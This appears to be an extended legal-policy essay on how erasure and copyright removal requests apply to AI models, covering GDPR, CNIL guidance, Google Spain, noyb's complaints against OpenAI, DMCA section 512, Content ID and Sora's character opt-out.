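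If the claim persists, the company can search the training data for it. Finding a matching report makes memorisation more plausible but, as Cooper and colleagues showed, doesn't prove it. If the search finds nothing, the model may still have learned the claim from a paraphrase that the search missed. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure in machine learning, argues that any assessment must examine the model itself.

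An invented claim can still be personal data. The EDPB counts inaccurate information that a model has inferred statistically as personal data, and CNIL gives the example of someone objecting because a model falsely attributes a crime to them or presents them as dead. An invented dismissal may be worse for the teacher than a memorised one, but there would be no news report to delete. Fernando's phone number may also be either invented or memorised. He can complain about the output under any of the three views, but a demand to erase the number from the weights would depend on the number being there.

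### Retrain, filter or refuse

A company may not have to remove a person's data even after it has established that its model holds them. CNIL weighs how sensitive the data are and how much harm their disclosure could cause against the cost and feasibility of the remedy.

In one CNIL example, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that gives users correct information about the offices such people hold. Retraining would be very expensive, and CNIL considers that the company may in principle refuse. In another example, an insurance model trained on real cases reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim in response to some questions. The person had not objected to being in the training data, and the company must in principle propose a solution.

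The cases differ in several ways at once. The information about the public figure is public and useful, whereas the settlement is private and nobody needs it to understand how insurance works. CNIL doesn't discuss a case like Fernando's, which involves a private person and a very large general model. Its criteria suggest that he could not insist on retraining but that the company should at least block his number, since the calls are a real nuisance and a filter for one number takes little effort to add.

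Where retraining is proportionate, the company can handle requests in batches. It normally has one month to respond, and may take two more if the requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells the requester. If no retraining is due by then, the company can use a filter until the model is retrained. It should also supply the retrained model to its customers and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it.

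Where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the outputs, but only if the company shows that the filter works and that users cannot get around it. Few filters would meet that standard if an authority applied it strictly. Graßhoff and colleagues point to documented ways around such filters and doubt that filtering can be more than an emergency measure.

Lawyers also disagree about retraining. Graßhoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that a person can demand it under Article 17, because no other method has been proven to guarantee erasure. Companies appear to assume the opposite. Divija Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that privacy teams delete the source data and exclude the person from future training, but leave existing models alone. Kota defends this practice where the training was lawful,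 the request comes from one person, and tests show no leak, but says no enforcement case has tested it.

### When the company cannot find the person

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that does not need to identify the people in its data does not have to keep or collect extra information just to do so. If the controller can demonstrate that it cannot identify a requester, most of that person's rights, including erasure, do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

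The rule has a good reason. CNIL gives the example of a company that blurs the faces in a set of photographs. It would be perverse to make the company keep the unblurred faces so that people could later ask for their removal. But AI developers can use the same rule for a very different problem. CNIL accepts that a developer generally can't find everything its model has memorised about a person without that person's help, and may be able to show that it can't identify the person within the model.

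Graßhoff and colleagues warn that this would be a "dangerous loophole" if authorities interpreted it too broadly. A company would be excused because of how it had built its product, and its excuse would be stronger the less it knew about what its model contained. They also acknowledge that testing a model for one person's data can reveal other people's, and they read Article 11 as prohibiting a company from processing additional information solely to identify someone. That reading goes further than the article's wording, which only removes the obligation to do so.

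The size of the loophole depends on what the company must do with the information a requester supplies. If it must run her prompts and some of its own, as CNIL recommends, it can't simply declare her impossible to find. She still has to supply a useful lead, though. A politician can quote an encyclopedia entry, but someone whose old forum posts ended up in a training set may not remember them and may never think of the prompt that would reproduce them.

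### Namesakes

Requesters often give a name first, but many people can share the same name. Suppose one Mia Müller is a dentist in Kiel and another was convicted of fraud in Graz. The dentist asks a chatbot who Mia Müller is, and it answers that she is a convicted fraudster. That is true of the woman in Graz. If the chatbot instead says that the dentist was convicted, it has combined details about the two women and made a false claim about the dentist.

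The company can't tell these cases apart from the name alone. CNIL advises companies to plan for namesakes by telling people which further details would help. The dentist might give her town and profession, which the company may use only to handle her request. Even then, a filter would be hard to write. Blocking the name would remove answers about both women and everyone else called Mia Müller. Blocking it only when the word "fraud" appears would hide a true fact about the other woman, and blocking only answers that mention dentistry would miss one that calls the dentist "the Kiel practitioner". Fernando's number would be much easier to filter because it has only one current holder.

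In late 2024, a crude name filter made OpenAI's ChatGPT stop with an error when it was about to write "David Mayer". Users soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had falsely said had gone to prison for bribery, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented a harassment accusation. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it let ChatGPT write the name again.

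The block stopped ChatGPT from telling false stories about Hood and Turley, but it also kept ChatGPT from writing true things about them or anyone else with the same name. A teacher with a Brian Hood in the class couldn't have used ChatGPT to write out the register. One David Mayer was a theatre historian who died in 2023, after years of trouble because a wanted militant had used his name as an alias. A filter that matches only the name would also confuse the two men.

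The episode also shows why CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have exercised their rights. Such a list is sensitive, so the company must keep it secure. Users can also work out who is on it. If a chatbot answers questions about a thousand people but cuts off its answer about one more, that person has probably objected, and an outsider may infer that the training data included information about them. CNIL asks companies to check whether a filter makes such membership inference easier.

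A general rule avoids this by treating everyone alike. The system could replace names, addresses and other personal details in any output with neutral substitutes, whether or not the person made a request. In the insurance model, this would protect the claimant without singling him out, and the model could still explain how settlements work.

The general rule would suit a general chatbot less well, because users expect it to name the mayor of a town or the author of a book. CNIL recommends the rule only where producing personal data is not the purpose of the output, and otherwise accepts a list. A company that wants its chatbot to answer questions about people will probably still need a list, and will have to decide which person each entry refers to.

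## Who decides a person's request

Once a company has found a person's data, it has to decide whether she is entitled to have it removed. If it refuses, Article 12 of the GDPR requires it to give her its reasons and to tell her that she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

She can complain for free in the country where she lives, where she works or where she thinks the breach took place. A non-profit group such as noyb can act for her. The authority can order the company to erase her data and can also fine it. If the company operates across the EU, the case usually goes to the authority in the country of its main European office, called the lead authority, under an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and if they can't agree, the EDPB decides.

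The person who made the request and the company can both challenge the authority's decision in court. In SCHUFA (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must review such decisions in full, including their substance. The person can also go to court if the authority gives her no update for three months, or sue the company directly.

These stages are the same for a shop's customer list and a chatbot, but most of the law on how a company should weigh a contested request was developed for search engines.

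### How Google came to decide first

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices announcing an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. He complained to the Spanish data protection authority about both the newspaper and Google. The authority rejected the complaint about the newspaper, which had printed the notices on a ministry's orders, but it told Google to remove the links, and Google challenged that decision in court.

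In Google Spain (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine is a controller, because its results for a name give anyone a profile of that person. Google could therefore have to delist a page, or drop it from those results, even if the page was lawful and stayed online. The person sends the request to the search engine, which must examine its merits. If the search engine refuses, the person can turn to an authority or a court.

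Delisting removes a link only from searches for the person's name. The test for granting it is much less precise, covering data that are inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, given their purpose and the time that has passed. The person's rights normally outweigh both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page, but the person's role in public life can reverse that.

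In November 2014 the European authorities published criteria for applying the test. A search engine operator should consider, for example, whether the person has a public role or was a child at the time, whether the information is accurate and current, whether it concerns her work or her private life, and whether it puts her at risk. If the information concerns a crime, the operator should also consider how serious and how old the offence is. No single criterion is decisive. In GC and Others (2019), the Court added a remedy short of removal. If a search leads to reports of an early stage of a prosecution, the operator may have to arrange the results so that reports of the current outcome come first.

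These criteria can shrink a request considerably. Mantelero (2026), in *One-Stop-Shop thematic case digest*, reviewed 551 cross-border decisions on erasure adopted up to January 2026. One Irish case concerned a 30-year prison sentence, imposed in 1993 and since served. The request initially covered more than 100 web addresses, but only twelve remained after the public's interest in the information was taken into account.

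By September 2019, Google had received about 845,000 requests covering 3.3 million web addresses and had delisted about 45% of those addresses.

### Who must prove a falsehood, and how far removal reaches

TU and RE v Google (2022) concerned two managers of a group of investment companies. A website had criticised the group's business model in articles illustrated with photographs of the managers' apparently luxurious life. The managers told Google that the articles contained false claims. Google refused to delist the articles because it could not tell whether the claims were accurate.

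The Court of Justice requires the person making the request to prove that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. She needs to supply only the evidence she could reasonably be expected to find, and does not first have to win a case against the publisher. If her evidence is good enough, the search engine must delist the page, without having to investigate the facts itself or hear the publisher. If the evidence leaves the matter unclear, the search engine may refuse, and she can go to an authority or a court. Once the search engine learns of such proceedings, it must add a warning to the search result.

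Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this ruling to the managers' case in 2023. The managers had not proved the articles false, so Google could keep the links, but it had to remove the small preview photographs, which gave users little information on their own.

Google v CNIL (2019) was about where a search engine must delist links. The French data protection authority had ordered Google to delist links on all its sites worldwide and fined it €100,000 for refusing. The Court of Justice held that EU law requires delisting on the versions for every member state, and measures that at least seriously discourage users in the EU from reaching the link through a non-EU version. EU law doesn't require worldwide delisting, but the Court left national authorities free to order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in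 2020.

### Should a private company be the first judge?

Critics of the Google Spain ruling object that Google has a stake in the requests it decides. It risks a complaint and a fine if it wrongly refuses a request, but loses only one link among billions by granting it, and the publisher has no right under the GDPR to complain about a wrongful removal. One would therefore expect Google to remove too much. Its figures are some evidence against this, since it refused to remove more than half of the addresses, but they don't show that it refused the right ones.

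The publisher and the public also have no right to be heard. A journalist may know that a convicted fraudster is back in business, a good reason to keep an old report findable, but nobody has to consult her. Google began telling site owners about delisted pages, but the Swedish authority fined the company in 2020, partly because these messages exposed the people who had made the requests.

The best argument for letting companies decide first is the number of requests. Google's figures up to 2019 average more than 400 a day, many of which require a judgement about someone's past, and no court or authority could hear them all first. A company can also act within days, which matters to a person whose new employer is about to search for her name.

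Defenders also point out that an authority and a court can correct the company's mistakes. This reply is weaker, because in practice only wrongful refusals get corrected, since the people refused have a reason to complain. Readers who never see a wrongly delisted page don't know there is anything to complain about. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provides outside appeal bodies for disputes over content, but the GDPR has no equivalent.

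### What carries over to models

The existing procedure applies unchanged to AI models. An AI company that is a controller has to answer the request, and the same authorities and courts can review its answer. The existing criteria can also be applied, because whether someone has a public role or was a child at the time doesn't depend on the technology.

The remedy is harder to apply to chatbots. The nearest equivalent to delisting is an output filter that stops a chatbot from repeating a claim when a user asks about the person by name. But a user can describe the person without naming them, and a chatbot can mention them in an answer about something else. Search engines have a milder form of this problem. Mantelero reports another Irish case in which a search company had delisted a page for one search term and argued that searches combining the person's name with place names did not qualify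 for delisting.

AI models also change a company's incentives, because filtering a model's output costs far less than retraining it. The company has a reason to offer a filter to everyone who requests removal, whatever they asked for. That filter may block more output than it should and still leave information in the weights that should have been removed.

The burden of proof on the requester in TU and RE made sense partly because Google was linking to someone else's article, whose publisher had its own freedom of expression. When a chatbot invents a conviction, there is no such publisher, because the company's own system produced the statement. Article 5 of the GDPR also makes the controller responsible for accuracy and for demonstrating it. There is a good argument that the requester should have to prove less in these cases. If the chatbot is repeating a newspaper report, the case is closer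 to TU and RE.

The geographical compromise works only for suppression. A company can turn on a filter for users in the EU and leave it off elsewhere, but retraining a model changes it for everyone who uses it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can't set different behavior for different countries.

Removal is also hard to prove. In a 2023 decision that Mantelero describes, the authority suggested that a company could prove erasure with a screenshot of a database search that no longer finds the person, but nobody can search a model's weights this way.

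### Complaints about ChatGPT

The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) follows one contested request through these stages. The Commission is Ireland's data protection authority and has been the lead authority for OpenAI since February 2024. The request was for access and later included an objection to training, but it raised the same practical problem as an erasure request, which is finding one person in the training data.

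In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train any model. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained in October to the Dutch data protection authority, which sent the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in April 2024. The Commission wrote to OpenAI that September.

OpenAI replied that it has no index linking its training data to particular people. It can search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but that won't find every passage about someone. It searched for the complainant's address and found nothing. It also promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

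The Commission asked the complainant to say if this was not enough. It received no reply, treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn, and signed the record in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. OpenAI had in effect limited the request to verified identifiers and future models, and no authority had to rule on whether that was sufficient.

Mantelero thinks authorities should try to settle such complaints by default where that is suitable. Opening a settlement procedure is often enough to make a company reconsider, and most of the cases in the digest were minor, such as marketing emails and unused accounts. Settlement seems sensible for those. For AI models, though, it leaves the next person with the same problem no precedent to rely on.

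Two complaints by noyb could produce a decision. The earlier one, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*, OpenAI refused his request to rectify or erase the data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI called correction technically impossible and offered to filter or block the data on certain prompts.

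The complaint was still pending 19 months after filing. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024 and decided in September that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. The Irish authority passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025.

The later complaint concerns a much more damaging invention. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). These claims were false, but the answer also gave his real home town, which could make them more believable to someone who knew him (Fortune, 2025).

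noyb (2025) filed the complaint with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, and Ireland had taken over as lead authority by the end of June. The group wants an order that OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. It kept the complaint going although OpenAI had since updated the model. Twenty months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending. An order in those terms would itself need a boundary, because "inaccurate results" could mean this one story, any false statement about Holmen, or false statements about anyone.

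There appears to be no published European decision from 2025 or 2026 that orders a company to erase one person's data from a model's weights. Kota remarked that no enforcement case had tested the practice of leaving existing models unchanged, and that still seems to be true.

### The Italian fine

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2024), fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. This is the best-known European penalty against the company, but it did not deal with erasure from a model and no longer stands. The Garante found that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training before it began using personal data, had informed people poorly, had no age checks, and had failed to notify the authority of a data breach in March 2023. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

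On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI because the Garante had lost the power to make it. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act against it. The Irish authority became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its formal proceedings. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland.

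The Garante had sent Ireland only the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that move or open an office while a case is under way, which says the problem arises mainly with continuing breaches. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and held that the test is whether an authority has already taken its final decision when the office is established. Otherwise, a court would have to examine the nature of each breach to find out which authority could deal with it.

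The judge annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final enforcement action in Europe over ChatGPT's launch, so the annulment left no final action in place.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that no authority may now be able to punish the early breaches, because Ireland's power comes from OpenAI's Irish office, which did not exist when those breaches ended. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU office, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. On the Rome court's reasoning, it could halt all those cases by opening an EU office shortly before the first fine. The court's concern for certainty is reasonable, since a company should know which authority it answers to, but that certainty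 does little for the people affected if the remaining authority cannot act, and the court did not explain how Ireland could.

The case matters to a person seeking removal mainly because of the procedure. Her request continues as long as the company holds her data, so Ireland can deal with it. But she may wait a long time, and a national authority that wants to act faster has to rely on narrow exceptions, such as urgent temporary measures.

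### How companies handle requests in practice

Few disputes end in a ruling, so most people depend on the company's first decision. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), adopted in February, is the broadest recent review of how such decisions are made. During 2025, 32 authorities used a common questionnaire to examine erasure practice, nine through formal investigations and 23 through fact-finding. They contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 answers, including 431 from public bodies and 325 from private companies.

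The sample was not representative. Each authority chose whom to ask, some left out questions, and a few allowed anonymous answers. Where the survey was voluntary, companies with poor procedures had a reason not to reply. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so the review is better evidence about ordinary organisations than about an AI company with millions of users.

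Respondents either almost never rejected a request or rejected more than half. The authorities that carried out enforcement actions found the refusals justified on the whole, which suggests that many of those with high rejection rates do have a legal reason to keep data. But more than a dozen authorities also reported problems with the exceptions. Some controllers applied them automatically without looking at the individual case. Some online publishers cited freedom of expression but had no record of weighing it against the person's rights. Other controllers couldn't say how many requests they had rejected, and some didn't tell people that they could complain, which can end a dispute before any authority hears of it.

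Many controllers also anonymised data instead of deleting it, often to keep it for statistics. This is lawful if nobody can identify the person any more. But some had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not count as erasure. The EDPB is preparing guidelines on what counts.

If an AI developer replaced a teacher's name with a code in its training data but left her school, her subject and the year of her dismissal, a reader could still recognise her.

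### When the model has been copied

Suppose a developer's model has memorised a false report about a dentist. A software firm adapts the model for booking appointments, and a chain of clinics runs the adapted version. The dentist finds the report through one of the clinics' websites and wants it removed.

Graßhoff and colleagues call such adapted versions "models in the dark", because the people affected, and often the original developer, don't know they exist. Companies in these supply chains typically know only their direct suppliers and customers. The dentist may therefore contact whichever company she finds. Each company that counts as a controller must handle her request for its own copy of the model, but erasure by one company doesn't affect the copies the others hold.

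The developer's further duties depend on how it supplied the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it has only one copy to change. If it has given the weights to particular companies, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the dentist asks, it must also tell her which companies they are. CNIL would also have the developer send those companies the corrected model.

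If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request, but Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to reach everyone. Meta's Llama models, for example, have been downloaded more than a billion times. The researchers suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as software makers do, though nobody could easily force users to install the updates.

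Correcting a model doesn't fix the versions already derived from it either. The software firm would have to repeat its adaptation on the corrected model, and the clinics would have to switch to the result. If the firm had combined several models, it might be hard to tell which one the report came from. Legally, there may also be no recipients of the dentist's data to notify. In Hamburg's view, weights contain no personal data, so handing over a model discloses nothing about her.

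Articles 17 and 19 mainly require notices to go down the chain, to those who received the data. If the dentist complains only to the clinics, the developer may never hear of it and may go on supplying the same model. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in Proximus (2022). A man had asked a Belgian telephone directory to leave him out, but his details reappeared after his phone company sent the directory an update. The Court held that the directory had to tell the phone company, as well as the other directories it supplied, that he had withdrawn his consent.

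The Proximus ruling depended on several companies sharing a single consent. AI developers usually claim a legitimate interest in training on public data and don't ask for consent, so it is uncertain whether a court would apply the ruling to them. For now, the dentist's best option is to write to all three companies, if she can identify them.

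## Copyright notices and opt-outs

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), sets out a procedure that a film studio can use when it finds its work on an American video site. The copyright owner finds the copy, the site takes it down, the uploader may object, and a court decides only if the owner and uploader still disagree. Copyright owners now send billions of removal requests a year, so there is good evidence of how the procedure works and where it fails. But it relies on several things that are missing when the request concerns a model.

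### How a notice works

A notice must name the copyrighted work and give the site enough information to find the infringing copy. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, this often means giving a specific web address. The sender must also state that they believe in good faith that neither the copyright owner nor the law authorises the use, and declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the owner.

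The site then has to remove the copy promptly and tell the uploader. If the uploader thinks the removal was a mistake, they can send a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury. The counter-notice must give their name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site must put the copy back after 10 to 14 business days unless the studio tells the site that it has sued the uploader.

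The site doesn't have to decide whether the copy infringes, or even act on the notice, but if it follows the procedure it owes no damages for what its users uploaded. The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, also protects the site from claims by the uploader if it removed the copy in good faith, told the uploader and respected any counter-notice. The site therefore has little to lose by obeying a bad notice and risks damages if it ignores a valid one.

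The copyright owner has to set the boundary of a removal request, one copy at a time. An owner with many works on the same site may send a representative list of them, but still has to show where the infringing copies are. If a studio has a film taken down and another user uploads it the next day, the studio normally has to send another notice.

### False notices and fair use

Anyone who knowingly makes a substantive false statement in a notice or counter-notice, about whether material infringes or whether it was removed by mistake, must pay the damages and legal costs of anyone the statement harms. The knowledge requirement weakens this penalty, because a sender who believes the false statement is not liable.

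In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second home video of her small son dancing to a Prince song. Universal Music had YouTube remove it, and Lenz sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. Because the law authorises fair use, an owner who hasn't considered it can't honestly state that the law does not authorise the video. But the court required only a sincere belief, not a reasonable one, so a sender who considers fair use and gets it badly wrong isn't liable.

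Judge Milan Smith argued for a stricter rule in his partial dissent to the Ninth Circuit's amended opinion in *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (March 2016). Under his rule, a sender who knows that it doesn't know whether its statement is true would be making a knowing misrepresentation. This would have been hard on companies that send notices by computer, since a program that only matches recordings doesn't assess fair use. The first version of the majority's opinion had suggested that algorithms might be an acceptable way to consider fair use at scale, but the court deleted that passage in 2016, which left the question open.

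### How often notices are wrong

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, made the best-known attempt to measure errors. They drew a random sample from about 108 million requests in a public archive and examined the material each one targeted. About 28% of the requests were questionable, for example because the sender had not identified the material clearly or the use might have been fair. In about 4%, the material was not the work the sender had named. According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, Google was acting on 97.5% of the requests it received, so most of the doubtful ones succeeded.

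Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that Google helped to pay for the research and that the archive consisted mainly of notices to Google. The second point is a real limitation, because a photographer who writes to a small web host may be more or less careful than a firm that reports millions of links to a search engine. The 28% is also a rate of doubtful requests, some of which would have proved valid on closer review. Joe Karaganis, one of the researchers, told TorrentFreak that human senders made even more mistakes on average than programs did. In his view, automation was a problem because it had raised the volume so much that nobody looked at the material any more.

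Copyright removal requests to Google Search grew from 250,000 a year about fifteen years ago to more than five billion in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Many of the 2025 requests were for pages that Google had not indexed.

YouTube handles most copyright complaints through Content ID, a private system it runs in addition to the statutory one. Approved copyright owners supply reference recordings, and software compares every upload with them. When the software finds a match, it makes a claim automatically, and the owner's settings determine whether YouTube blocks the video, gives the owner the video's advertising revenue or only tracks the video. YouTube processed 2.5 billion of these claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak (*YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*).

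| Stage | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Automated claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
| Claims that reached the point where the owner had to sue or give up | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

Uploaders accepted 99.5% of the automated claims, but that doesn't show the claims were correct. In over 90% of cases the owner took the advertising revenue and left the video up, so an uploader with few viewers had little reason to object. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals requested through YouTube's ordinary web form, almost twenty times the rate for automated claims. Part of that gap may come from false claims rather than the loss of the video, because anyone can use the form, and YouTube suspected a false claim of ownership in more than 6% of the requests made through it.

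An earlier edition of Google's *Transparency Report*, covering the second half of 2023, explains that an uploader wins a dispute when the claimant drops the claim or fails to answer in time. The uploaders' 67% success rate therefore counts claims that the claimants did not think worth defending, although nobody had found them to be wrong. Uploaders who lost a dispute and appealed won 75% of the time in 2025, which suggests that many initial refusals were also weak.

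*Out of Tune?*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, tested Content ID by uploading several thousand private videos. It found the technology to be advanced and looked for the faults in the institutions around it. This makes sense, because even a perfect match doesn't show whether the person who supplied the reference file owns the recording or whether the uploader had a right to use it.

### Applying the procedure to a model

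Suppose the studio wants an image generator to stop drawing one of its characters. It can name the character as easily as it can name a film on a video site, but it can't give the location of a picture to remove, because the picture doesn't exist until a user asks for it. The studio could send the company a prompt and the resulting picture, but the same prompt may give a different picture next time, and a hundred other prompts may also produce the character. The studio also can't point to a place in the model's weights.

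The studio therefore has to describe a kind of picture, and the company has to turn that description into a rule. Section 512 mostly avoids disputes about boundaries because each notice concerns a file that both sides can look at. A request about a model brings those disputes back, and the company decides how far the request reaches, although it decides almost nothing under section 512.

Notices would work better for training data and for any store of documents the system searches, since both consist of separate files. A photographer could list the web addresses of her pictures, and the company could delete the pictures before training its next model. She would first have to find out that the company had them, and few developers publish a full list of their training data. Even after the deletion, the new model might draw what she wanted removed, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse.

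A blocked AI output also has no uploader to object. Lenz knew that her video had disappeared and cared enough to sue, but someone whose prompt a generator refuses loses a few seconds of work and may never learn that a studio's request was the reason. The company has no file to restore, so a counter-notice would have nothing to refer to. Search engines already have a similar problem, because the duty to tell the uploader and respect a counter-notice applies to sites that host material, not to those that link to it. On YouTube, uploaders' objections overturned more than eight million claims in 2025. A company that blocks outputs on request would have no comparable way to learn of its mistakes unless it built one, for example by telling users which rule had blocked a picture and letting them contest it. In a lawsuit over song lyrics, the music publishers and Anthropic agreed on a procedure for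 the publishers' complaints, but chatbot users are not parties to such agreements.

An over-broad filter can also harm the public much more than a mistaken notice, because it affects every future picture that any user tries to make, not just one video. When a court considers an injunction against a site that section 512 protects, the statute requires it to consider whether the order would interfere with access to lawful material elsewhere. A company that writes its own filter after a letter from a studio has no such duty.

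### Whether section 512 covers generative AI

The usual reading of section 512, which its text supports, is that it doesn't protect a company from claims over what its model generates. The protection for hosts applies to infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user", and a user who types a prompt has not given the company a finished picture to store. The protection for networks covers material that passes through unchanged, and the one for search engines covers links to other people's pages. A model fits none of these descriptions, because the company chose the training data and its own system produced the picture. A Munich court, applying German law, has held OpenAI rather than its users responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's outputs.

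An AI product may still include parts that section 512 covers. If users post their generated videos to a public feed, the company can argue that it stores those posts at the users' direction. A chatbot that links to a web page is acting much like a search engine. But protection for storing or linking to a video would not cover generating it.

If this reading is right, an AI company gains no immunity by acting on a notice. It may still want to act, because a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and an ignored complaint is good evidence of wilfulness. The DMCA's penalty for false notices applies to misrepresentations "under this section", so a studio that exaggerates its rights in a letter to an AI company may face no penalty under the Act.

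### What a copyright owner can ask for

A copyright owner who sues has to show that the defendant copied the work and that the copy is substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, the test for substantial similarity has two stages. Experts may help with the first, which compares specific elements such as plot, dialogue or character design after unprotected material is set aside. In the second, a jury decides whether an ordinary person would find the works substantially similar in overall concept and feel. Other federal courts use different versions of the test.

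The difficulty is much older than AI. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a playwright claimed that a film had copied her comedy about a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry each other. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that as a description of a play leaves out more and more of what happens, it eventually covers only an idea, which anyone may use. He wrote of the line between expression and idea, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." The playwright lost because the film shared little with her play beyond the theme and some stock characters.

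Content ID largely avoids this problem because it looks for the same recording or melody. A filter for a character has to detect that character in new pictures. Software can measure how closely a new picture resembles a film still, but it would also have to discount generic elements of superhero films, such as a cape or a skyline at night, and predict how a jury would judge the rest. It would then have to assess fair use with no information about what the user will do with the picture.

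Companies are trying to automate at least part of the judgement. *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?* (Cheng, 2026) describes a tool from the startup CopySight that studios and artists can use to check AI-made media for copyright problems. A lawyer could reasonably use a risk score to decide which scenes to look at first. Using the score to block outputs is harder to justify, because the law sets no cut-off.

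A removal request can also ask for things that copyright doesn't protect. In March 2025, users of ChatGPT's new image generator made many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Ghibli could object to a close copy of one of its characters, but anyone may imitate its style, including its soft colours and way of drawing faces. A newspaper can likewise object when a chatbot repeats its article at length, but not when the chatbot reports the facts in different words.

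A company may agree to block imitations of an artist's style even though copyright law doesn't require it. OpenAI, for example, set its 2025 image generator to refuse prompts for the style of a living artist. There are decent reasons for this, since a machine can produce imitations faster than any human rival and may take the artist's commissions. But this gives artists control over style that Congress chose not to give them, and other people who work in the same style had no say. It would be better for companies to state which of their blocks rest on copyright and which are a courtesy, so that a user who objects knows which reason to dispute.

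### Sora

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator, with an app on which users could share what they made. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reports that Sora was not supposed to generate recognisable public figures without their consent, and that users who lent their own likeness to the app could decide who might use it. Fictional characters, by contrast, were allowed by default until their owner objected.

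OpenAI told studios and talent agencies about the policy and gave them a form for objecting, but according to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), owners could not ask for blanket protection of all their works. They had to name each character they wanted blocked or flag particular videos. A studio with a century of cartoons would have had to list many characters, and an illustrator without an agent might not have known the form existed. Meanwhile, users made videos of Ronald McDonald in an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind* and of SpongeBob giving a speech as a dictator.

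A single request to block a character covered videos that nobody had made yet, which a section 512 notice doesn't do. But copyright law normally requires permission before someone copies a work, and owners don't lose that right by not opting out. In CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley predicted that a lot of the cartoon videos would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was exposing itself to many lawsuits. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports that OpenAI had itself complained that opt-out rules for training data would be hard to implement, and suggests that blocking a named character may be easier than removing it from a training set.

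The policy lasted three days. On 3 October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Sora update #1* that rights holders would get "more granular control" over characters, similar to the opt-in rule for likenesses. They could specify how Sora used a character or forbid its use altogether, and OpenAI would try to share revenue with those who allowed it. Altman warned that some videos would still get through the restrictions. Cartoon Brew described the change as a move closer to opt-in. The post did not establish a full opt-in, because Altman did not say whether Sora could use a character whose owner never replied.

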